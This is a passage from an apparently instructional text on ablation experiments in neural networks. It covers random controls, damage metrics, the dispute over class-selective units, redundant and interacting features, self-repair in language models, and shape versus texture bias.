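An experimenter who tests the frozen network needs some way to tell the loss of a particular feature from general damage. The usual comparison is with random features. Li and Subramani draw a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type, and calculate

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

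If the intact model scores 90%, removing the random set leaves 80% and removing the circuit leaves 35%, then necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5. A value near zero can also mean that the intact model performed little better than chance. On a true-or-false logic task, Gemma-2-2B scored only 51% with all its parts in place, about what guessing would give, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy much.

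The random set should match the feature in number and also in the size of the change that removal makes to the activations or, for latents, in how often they are active. A random direction in a large space usually carries only an average share of the variance, while a chosen direction may carry far more. Deleting the chosen direction would then change the activations more, and part of the extra harm could come from the size of that change. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched firing rates, and in their tests of the second head they compared each removal with twenty such controls.

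Hameed and colleagues add two checks for tabular data. They train a model on shuffled labels to measure how well a model can perform when the features carry no information about the labels. If an ablated model performs worse than this baseline, they suspect that abnormal inputs are distorting its predictions. They also add four columns of random numbers to the data before training. Any real feature that scores lower in importance than these columns probably doesn't matter, and changes in performance after its removal can mostly be ignored.

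Removing a feature tests only one alternative value for its activation. A dose-response curve tests many by multiplying the activation by a factor *s* and recording the result for values of *s* below and above 1. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this with another latent in the neutrino model, whose average activation rose with event brightness. Setting it to zero increased the direction head's error by 15.0 degrees on bright events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones, which someone might take as evidence that the head uses brightness.

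The curve was V-shaped, with the lowest error at the latent's natural value and higher error when the experimenters lowered or raised it. Similar latents in all four autoencoders they trained gave the same pattern. They conclude that the latent helps keep the activations in a state the head can handle, and that the head doesn't treat a larger value as "more brightness". The latent's activation also had almost no correlation with brightness across events (0.05), which is consistent with this.

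We can't settle the matter from the V shape alone, because a feature that the network uses properly would produce one too. In the three-feature network, multiplying h1 by *s* adds an error of (s − 1)², and multiplying h3 by *s* adds 25.01·(s − 1)². Both curves have their minimum at s = 1, although h1 carries half of the main signal and h3 carries almost nothing. Replacing each unit with its mean separates the two, because it adds an error of 1 for h1 and only 0.01 for h3. The same replacement would help with the neutrino latent. If the direction head did nearly as well with the latent's average over similar events as with its true value, the 15 degrees would mostly reflect a missing constant.

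Plotting the output can be more informative than plotting the error. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues rescaled the same latent, the second head's predicted error moved steadily in one direction as the latent grew, so that head responds to how large the latent is.

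## Choosing how to score the damage

An ablation usually changes a network's output at least slightly on every test example, and the experimenter has to reduce those changes to one number per feature. The choice of measure can change which of two features ranks as more important.

| Score | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Share of all test examples that the network gets right | Damage to one small class, gains that cancel losses, and changes too small to alter an answer |
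| Accuracy on one class | Share of that class's examples that the network gets right | Damage to other classes, and false alarms |
| Loss | How little probability the network gives the right answers | Whether any answer changed |
| Change in the output distribution | Distance between the output probabilities before and after | Whether the change was for the better or the worse |
| Change in one answer's score | How strongly the network favours that answer | What happened to the other answers |

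Loss and accuracy can disagree because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose a test has 50,000 images, split evenly among 1,000 classes, and the loss on an image is minus the natural logarithm of the right label's probability. Removing unit A lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.001 on all 50 images of one class, so the network misclassifies them. The loss on each of these images rises by ln(800), or 6.7, but the average over the whole test rises by only 0.0067. Removing unit B lowers the right label's probability by a hundredth of its value on every image. This adds 0.01 to the average loss but may not change any answers, so B can look more important than A by loss and less important by accuracy.

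Accuracy also misses changes that cancel out. If an ablation makes 300 right answers wrong and 300 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 600 answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed language models, recommends counting these changes, which it calls "flips".

Experimenters often use KL divergence to measure how much an ablation changes a model's output, regardless of which answers are right. If *p* is an answer's probability before the ablation and *q* its probability after, KL is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all answers. An average KL of 0.01 can come from a KL of 0.01 at every position in a text, or from a KL of 1 at one position in a hundred and 0 at the rest. Small changes everywhere tend to flip, or change, more of the model's choices. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared pairs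 of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL ranked the two models in the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs that shared an original model and a text, 8.1% of pairs across texts, and 10.8% of pairs across models. If ablation behaves like compression, KL is a fairly reliable guide to flips when ranking features within one model on one test set, but is less reliable between models.

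Total variation (half the sum of |p − q|) tracked flips more closely. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 in 95% of the 802 compressed models.

Studies of language models often score a single answer by its probability or by its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace activations, warns that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. With two possible answers, for example, adding 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises a probability of 0.25% only to 1.8%. The difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show whether a third answer has overtaken both.

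*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and found that the MLP blocks at the last token of the subject's name appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If the model already gives that answer a 99% probability, removing such a component can raise it by at most one percentage point.

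### When one class disappears

Suppose the network correctly classifies 75% of the 50 images in one class of a 50,000-image test, and removing a unit reduces this to zero without affecting any other class. The network loses 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 correct answers, or about 38. Overall accuracy falls by 37.5/50,000, or 0.075 percentage points.

That is smaller than the standard error of the overall accuracy, which is √(0.75 × 0.25/50,000), or 0.19 points, if overall accuracy is also about 75%. Someone who tested the intact and damaged networks on separate sets of 50,000 images could not detect the loss of the class.

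Testing both networks on the same images solves most of this problem, because only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the removal had no tendency to help or hurt, each of these images would be equally likely to favor either network. The chance that all 38 would favor the same network is 2 × (1/2)³⁸, or about one in 140 billion.

Real ablations also disturb other classes. Suppose another 200 answers go from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right, making 238 losses and 200 gains. The difference is still 38, but its standard error is about √438, or 21, so the total is no longer clear evidence of damage. The count by class is, because one class has 38 losses among its 50 images while the others average 0.2 losses each.

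But the worst-hit of 1,000 classes can look bad by luck. Suppose an ablation changes 1,000 answers at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, spread evenly over the classes. The worst-hit class will more likely than not have a net loss of at least 4 of its 50 images, a drop of 8 points that would not recur on new images. An experimenter can guard against this by picking the class on half of the images and measuring the drop on the other half, or by comparing the drop with that of the worst-hit class under each of several random ablations.

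### The dispute over selective units

In 2018, the choice between overall and class accuracy became central to a dispute about class-selective units, which respond mainly to one category. Researchers had often presented such units as explanations of what a network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used ablation to check whether networks depend on them. They defined

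selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over all the others. A unit that averages 8 on zebras and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the change in loss over the whole test set. In their CIFAR-10 networks, setting a unit to zero did less damage than setting it to its mean activation. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 on the digits and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage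 than removing unselective ones. They concluded that selectivity predicts importance poorly, that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that methods that focus on studying these units may mislead.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, and ResNet18, a more modern one, on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For each unit they silenced, they recorded the drop in overall accuracy and added a second score, the drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class.

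One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points, while the overall drops were all below 1 point.

These drops are for the worst-hit of 365 classes, so chance could account for part of them. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, deleted one of the new axes, and rotated back. Random directions have the same chance of a large drop in some class, but their worst-class drops were smaller than those of the units.

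Zhou and colleagues also found that ablating more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, in AlexNet trained on Places. But ablating more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues described this second correlation as particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put it at about 0.22 and called it significant but relatively weak, because many highly selective units were unimportant. (Barrett and Morcos had also worked on the first study.) A rank correlation of 0.22 means that the units' selectivity ranks account for only about 5% of the variation in their damage ranks.

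Selectivity was better at indicating which class would be damaged most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each unit's selectivity for every class, using three copies of AlexNet. In two other copies, it correctly predicted the most damaged of the 365 classes for 38% of units.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the score. When classes are equally large, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops in each class. Removing a unit that serves only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if that class depends on the unit completely. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.2 points in every class will rank above it. Morcos and colleagues used loss, which has no such limit, but one class still contributes only a thousandth of the average.

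The dilution can't explain everything, though. Morcos and colleagues found the negative correlation on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the dilution there should be a hundred times weaker than on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

### Later evidence about selective units

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found both patterns in one experiment. They deleted single units from two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. In the earlier layer, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in overall loss was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In the later layer, it was only about −0.1 for both networks.

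Kanda and colleagues then took the 597 AlexNet units that were more selective than the median and whose deletion had lowered the overall loss. Deleting such a unit typically raised the loss on the category it responded to most strongly and lowered it on the others. The drop on the other categories was nearly guaranteed, because those categories make up 99.9% of the total and the units had been picked for lowering the overall loss when deleted. The rise is informative, but it was tiny and came from only five images per category, which the researchers had chosen because the networks classified them best.

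Larger effects on single classes appear when experimenters choose units by how much damage their removal does. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16 trained on Places. They scored each class with a balanced test of whether the network could tell that class from all others, so guessing gives 50% and false alarms lower the score. For ski resorts, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on training images, then removed the top 20 and tested on new images. Accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. An overall score can therefore hide a large loss on one class, though this result doesn't show that choosing units by selectivity would have found the same 20.

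The dispute is also about which units to compare. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) trained fully connected networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, then removed units in order of their selectivity or their information about the class. Over the whole network, high-ranking units seemed no more important than others, much as Morcos and colleagues had found. Within a single layer, high-ranking units generally did matter more, at least in networks with ReLU. Later layers tend to have more selective units but also more duplication, so removing a unit there does less harm. Ranking units from all layers together can therefore reverse the relationship found within each layer, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

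But Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately. Most of their negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers can't have produced that result, so the two studies' results may differ because they used different kinds of network or because Amjad and colleagues removed many units together.

The index is a ratio, so it ignores how active a unit is. A unit that averages 0.02 on zebras and 0 on everything else scores a perfect 1, though removing it may change nothing. A high score is also weak evidence that a unit detects its class reliably. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe an AlexNet unit with a selectivity of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, but those were only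 5% of the 1,241 monarch images, and 72 other monarch images didn't activate it at all. At the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from the rest, over 99% of the images above it showed something else, although monarchs made up less than 0.2% of all images, so even a good detector would produce many false positives. A weak link between this index and damage may therefore partly reflect a poor measure of selectivity.

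The class-level pattern also appears outside image classifiers. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that in a general-purpose audio model, silencing units specific to certain classes, such as the 26 shared by classical music and jazz, affected classification more than silencing random units.

### Training networks to be less selective

None of these ablations can show whether a network has to learn selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, built selectivity into the training objective:

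loss = ordinary classification loss − α · (average selectivity).

The average runs over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. Training lowers the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

Without the selectivity penalty, ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With the penalty at α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

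The penalty could have merely shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too, though much less in the last two convolutional layers.

They concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This doesn't conflict with the finding that AlexNet needed its bed unit to recognise youth hostels, because a trained network can depend on units that the task doesn't require, as with the VGG-19 filters whose loss retraining made up for. The two experiments would still test different things if they scored damage in the same way.

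Whether networks need selectivity also depends on the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and saw selectivity jump during the first pass through the data, then fall over the next few passes in all but the last group of layers. Strongly penalizing selectivity (α = −20) in the early and middle layers clearly lowered final accuracy when the penalty applied from the start, but barely lowered it when the penalty began after one to five passes. So at least some of the selective units in a finished network may be left over from a stage when they were useful.

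Their ablations of the finished networks fit this. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units first did less damage to overall accuracy than removing units at random, but in the last group of layers it did more.

The worst-class score that Zhou and colleagues introduced measures the class that suffers most, which isn't always the class the unit responds to. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a test that would fix this. The experimenter names a feature in advance, such as curves, removes the units selective for it, and measures accuracy only on images that contain it, such as pictures of round objects. If the network needs the selectivity of those single units, accuracy on these images should fall in proportion to how selective the units are. If removing a direction that represents curves across many units lowers accuracy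 more, the network relies more on the combination of units than on any single one.

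## Removing features together when they can stand in for one another

An experimenter who removes only one feature at a time can't distinguish a feature that the network ignores from one that another feature can replace. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to remove features together.

### Two units that carry the same information

Suppose *x* is 0 or 1 equally often, and the task is to output *x*. A network has two units, x1 and x2, which both equal *x* on every input. We remove a unit by setting it to 0.

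If the network outputs x1 OR x2, which is 1 when at least one unit is 1, removing either unit alone doesn't lower accuracy because the other still gives the right answer. Removing both makes the output 0 every time, which is right half the time, so accuracy falls by 0.5. If the network instead outputs x1 AND x2, which is 1 only when both units are 1, removing either unit or both makes the output 0 every time and lowers accuracy by 0.5.

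Someone who added up the single drops would get 0 for the OR network and 1.0 for the AND network, although each has only 0.5 to lose. The interaction between two features measures this mismatch:

interaction = drop from removing both − drop from removing the first − drop from removing the second.

The interaction is +0.5 for OR and −0.5 for AND. When it is zero, the damage from removing both features equals the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In the earlier two-feature network, for example, removing h1 or h2 alone adds an error of 1, and removing both adds 2.

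These results depend on the replacement value. If we set x1 to 1 instead of 0, the AND network outputs x2 and loses nothing, while the OR network always outputs 1 and loses 0.5. Li and Janson's rule, which picks the least damaging constant, would choose 1 for the AND network and 0 for the OR network, so removing a single feature would cause no loss in either. That is the right result if we want to know whether x2 still carries the information. But deleting a unit from the AND network and leaving a zero in its place will still break the network.

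A popular way to divide credit among features that interact is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where *S* runs over all sets of features that leave out *i*, |S| is the number of features in *S*, and v(S) is the accuracy when only the features in *S* are intact. The formula gives the average gain from restoring feature *i* when someone removes all the features and then restores them in random order.

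Two features can be restored in two orders. In the OR network, restoring x1 first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and restoring it second adds nothing, so its value is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. In the AND network, restoring x1 first adds nothing and restoring it second adds 0.5, so its value is again 0.25. By symmetry, x2 also gets 0.25 in both networks. The values add up to the total drop of 0.5, as Shapley values always do, but they are the same for both networks even though removing just one feature lowers accuracy only in the AND network.

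### OR and AND in a language model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small. They ran two tests on each edge, the connection that carries one component's output to another. The first starts from the intact model and replaces the edge's value with its value on a slightly altered sentence. The second starts from the altered sentence and restores the edge's original value.

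In an OR pair, removing one edge from the intact model has no effect, but restoring one edge in the altered run brings the output back. In an AND pair, removing one edge damages the output, but restoring one has no effect. If the edges' effects add up, removing or restoring either one changes the output. Chen and colleagues therefore labelled an edge OR if only restoration found it, AND if only removal found it, and ADDER if both did. They kept the two lists about equally long, because a much longer removal list would have led them to label some ADDER edges as AND.

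They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing two ADDER edges changed the output much more than removing one, while removing one or two AND edges changed it by similar amounts. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but the labelling nearly guaranteed this, since edges were labelled OR when removal failed to detect them. Comparing the labels with an earlier analysis of the same model on the gift-giving sentences gives better evidence. OR edges into a component came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND edges typically came from components with different functions.

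This also explains why automated circuit searches can find different circuits on different runs. A search that deletes edges one by one will discard the first OR edge it tries and keep the last, so the result depends on the order in which it tests the edges.

### Removing units one after another

In cumulative ablation, the experimenter removes units one at a time without putting any back, and plots performance against the number removed. Amjad and colleagues chose this method because removing a single unit from a network with many duplicate units often has almost no effect. They also cite Meyes and colleagues, who found that removing a pair of units together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

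Amjad and colleagues recorded only whether each unit was on or off for each image, then ranked the units separately by entropy, mutual information, and a version of class selectivity. Entropy is highest for a unit that is on for half of the images, and mutual information measures how much a unit's state narrows down the class. The researchers set units to zero from the bottom of a ranking, from the top, or in random order. If a ranking tracks importance, removing units from the bottom should do less damage than removing them at random, and removing them from the top should do more.

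The curves showed duplication that removing units one at a time would have missed. In the 500-unit last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, about 100 of the high-ranking units were enough for full performance, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranking units to destroy the network's ability to classify. The previous layer had less duplication. About 70 of its 250 units were active, and removing them destroyed performance, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

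Each point on the curve shows the effect of removing all the units up to that point, so we shouldn't read the step between two points as the importance of one unit. In the OR network, the unit removed second appears to cause the whole loss, while in the AND network the unit removed first does. Changing the order of removal changes the step assigned to each unit, but the curve still ends at the same point.

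The ranking can also fail if it scores units separately. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units that each have zero mutual information with the class, although the class is 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Removing the lowest-ranked units first would remove both early, and the network would lose all its information about the class. Single ablation does better here than the ranking, because removing either unit reduces accuracy to chance.

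### Self-repair in language models

In the OR network, removing x1 does not change the value of x2. In language models, however, later components can change their output when an earlier one is removed, which partly makes up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how layers stand in for one another in a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and a final step turns the total into logits. The *direct effect* of a layer is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the experimenter removes the layer's output and lets later layers respond. The team used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed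 a layer's output by replacing it with the layer's output on other prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal can also disrupt later layers. When the team removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the top answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the size of this compensation.

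McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show that a total effect of zero can have two causes. Let *x* normally equal the input *u*, and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u).

If f = −x, the rest of the network cancels *x*, and *y* is always 0. If instead f is 0 when x = u and *u* otherwise, then *x* normally supplies the answer and a backup supplies it when *x* is wrong, so *y* is always *u*. Setting *x* to 0 leaves *y* unchanged in both cases, although *x* contributes nothing to the output in the first case and normally supplies all of it in the second.

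Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn self-repair because of dropout, a training method that switches off random units. But this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They defined

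self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes raised the right answer's logit.

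Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before the final step, the model divides the running total by a number *S* that is proportional to the total's size (a step called LayerNorm). Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number *S′*, which magnifies everything that remains. If no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

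Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as rough. They advise either holding *S* fixed during the ablation or avoiding replacing heads with zero, which changes the scale most.

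Some individual neurons also compensate for a removed head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP block that compensated the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested, but which neuron did this varied from prompt to prompt.

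Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, that the running total may serve as a draft answer and each layer corrects the errors that remain in it. If an early head doesn't make its correction, a later head with the same ability makes it instead. They acknowledge that some common types of head don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against this as a general account.

### Backups or counterweights

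The cause of self-repair affects what a small drop means. If a later neuron was already cancelling 70% of a head's contribution before the ablation, the head's net contribution was small. Ablation measures this correctly, while the direct effect overstates it. If a backup starts working only after the head is removed, the head may have supplied most of the answer in the intact model, and ablation understates its role.

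Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for standing opposition. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the strength λ of the neurons' true-or-false signal. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its natural value, at λ = −1 it has its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict, and fitted

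contribution = a + γλ.

If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those 68, so their contribution rose as the signal weakened. The fitted lines predicted results at new values of λ fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response here.

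This evidence comes from one task and from components that Ahmad and colleagues had picked because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. A negative slope also doesn't prove opposition, because a backup that normally helps a little and helps more as the signal weakens has a negative slope too. A negative contribution at λ = 1 does show opposition, and they found one in the example they feature from each model.

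An ordinary ablation can also overshoot far on their scale. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. For the true statement, λ = 0 gives the halfway point of 5, and each step of 1 in λ moves the output by 1. Setting the neuron to zero then corresponds to λ = −5, while its value on the false statement corresponds to only λ = −1.

Backups matter in the gift-giving sentences. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads contribute heavily to predicting the right name, and earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main heads, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the single removals added up. When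 they removed the main heads but froze the backups at their usual outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had made up for part of the loss.

The backups were already contributing positively, so this is more than a loss of opposition to the answer. Other recent work also suggests that both processes occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one after another. As more heads were removed, backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

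In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in intact models from five of seven families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions). When they weakened a layer's output, the next layer opposed it less. When they removed it completely, the next layer's output could point the same way as the removed output, most strongly in early layers. If the next layer had only stopped opposing the removed output, the similarity would have been about zero. But they warn that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

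### Features that cancel

Removing features together can also hide an effect. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit and component B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though removing either one alone moves it by 5.

This matters when someone claims that a small set of components explains an output. A weak test removes all the supposedly unimportant components at once and checks that the output stays the same. A and B would pass this test together and count as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring that any subset of the unimportant pieces of the weights can be removed without changing the output. Removing A alone breaks the output, so A and B must both count as important.

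They use an extreme case to show how little passing the weak test proves. Each training input gets its own invented component, which produces the right output for that input alone and counts as important only there. One more component, which never counts as important, makes the total equal the network's real weights. On every input, removing all the unimportant components leaves the one that gives the right output, so the invented components pass the weak test perfectly. But they amount to a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works. They would generally fail the stricter test, because leaving some of the other components in place would disturb the output.

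The stricter requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains one input and another set explains a second, keeping both sets should preserve the outputs for both inputs.

A set of *k* unimportant pieces has 2ᵏ subsets, usually far too many to test. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people would realistically make, because a determined search for harmful subsets can exploit small random interference from pieces that hardly matter.

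Even a perfect pass doesn't show that the network makes no use of the pieces labeled unimportant. In the OR network, we could call x1 important and x2 unimportant, and the claim would pass because the output is the same with or without x2. It would also pass if we swapped the labels. The test shows that x1 is enough on its own, but not whether the network also uses x2.

### What to remove first

The table shows how many times the experimenter must run the test set after first running it once on the intact network. The example is GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads.

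| What to remove | Runs for *n* features | Runs for 144 heads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | n | 144 | Features that cover for each other |
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 10,296 | Cover shared by three or more features |
| A chosen group | 1 per group, plus controls | 21 with 20 random groups | Members that cancel |
| One after another | n per order | 144 | Effects that appear only in another order |
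| Every possible subset | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 2 × 10⁴³ | No combination |

Single removals come first because they require few runs and find the features that no other feature can replace. Testing every pair is practical for 144 heads, but 10,000 units would require about 50 million runs. In a large network, it makes sense to test only pairs that seem likely to serve the same function, such as units that respond to the same inputs.

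If three units each carry the whole answer and the network needs only one of them, removing any one or two will look harmless. Only removing all three reveals that the network depends on them, so the next step is to remove whole groups of similar features. If removing a group does no harm, the experimenter should also remove random halves of it, in case its members' effects cancel out.

Once single removals have identified a main group, the method of Gong and colleagues can be used to search for its backups in fewer runs than testing every combination would take. The experimenter removes each remaining feature once with the main group in place and once without it, and looks for features whose removal has a larger effect when the main group is gone. With three main heads and 141 others, this takes 284 runs, including one of the intact model. On the gift-giving sentences, a score based on this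 increase ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. The score was much less reliable in wider tests, where its rank correlation with the repair each head carried averaged only 0.12.

Cumulative removal comes last because it needs a ranking to follow. The experimenter should run it within one layer at a time, from both ends of the ranking, and compare the curves with those from several random orders. Random orders can also be used to estimate Shapley values, with each order taking *n* runs. A thousand orders of GPT-2 small's heads would take about 144,000 runs, and the averages would still not distinguish OR from AND, so the experimenter should also keep the drops from each order.

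## Comparing unlike features: shape and texture in image classifiers

Here "feature" means a property of the image, such as shape or texture. The effects of removing shape and texture are harder to compare than the drops in performance from removing two units, because an experimenter can remove both units in exactly the same way. Removing an object's outline and removing its surface pattern take different operations, and it isn't obvious when two such operations are equally strong. Researchers disagree about whether convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on shape or on texture, and their answers depend on the test.

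### Pictures that combine two categories

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by showing networks silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but this could have been because the images looked so unlike the training photographs. They therefore designed a cue conflict test, which uses more natural-looking images of objects with the shape of one category and the texture of another.

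They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 textures, three from each category. An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur, while a bottle's texture was a picture of many bottles. They kept only photographs and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. The score is

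shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape's category and n_texture the number that match the texture's. Answers that match neither don't count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks classified by texture more often than by shape. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias was 81%, so the architecture alone doesn't cause a texture bias.

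### Preference is not dependence

A network can favor one cue in a conflict without depending on it. Suppose a network gives a category 2 points if the shape belongs to it and 3 points if the texture does, then picks the category with the most points. Shown a cat with elephant skin, it picks "elephant" by 3 points to 2. It follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" gets all 5 points. It still wins with 2 points if we remove the texture, and with 3 if we remove the shape, so removing either cue alone doesn't change the classification, as in the earlier OR network.

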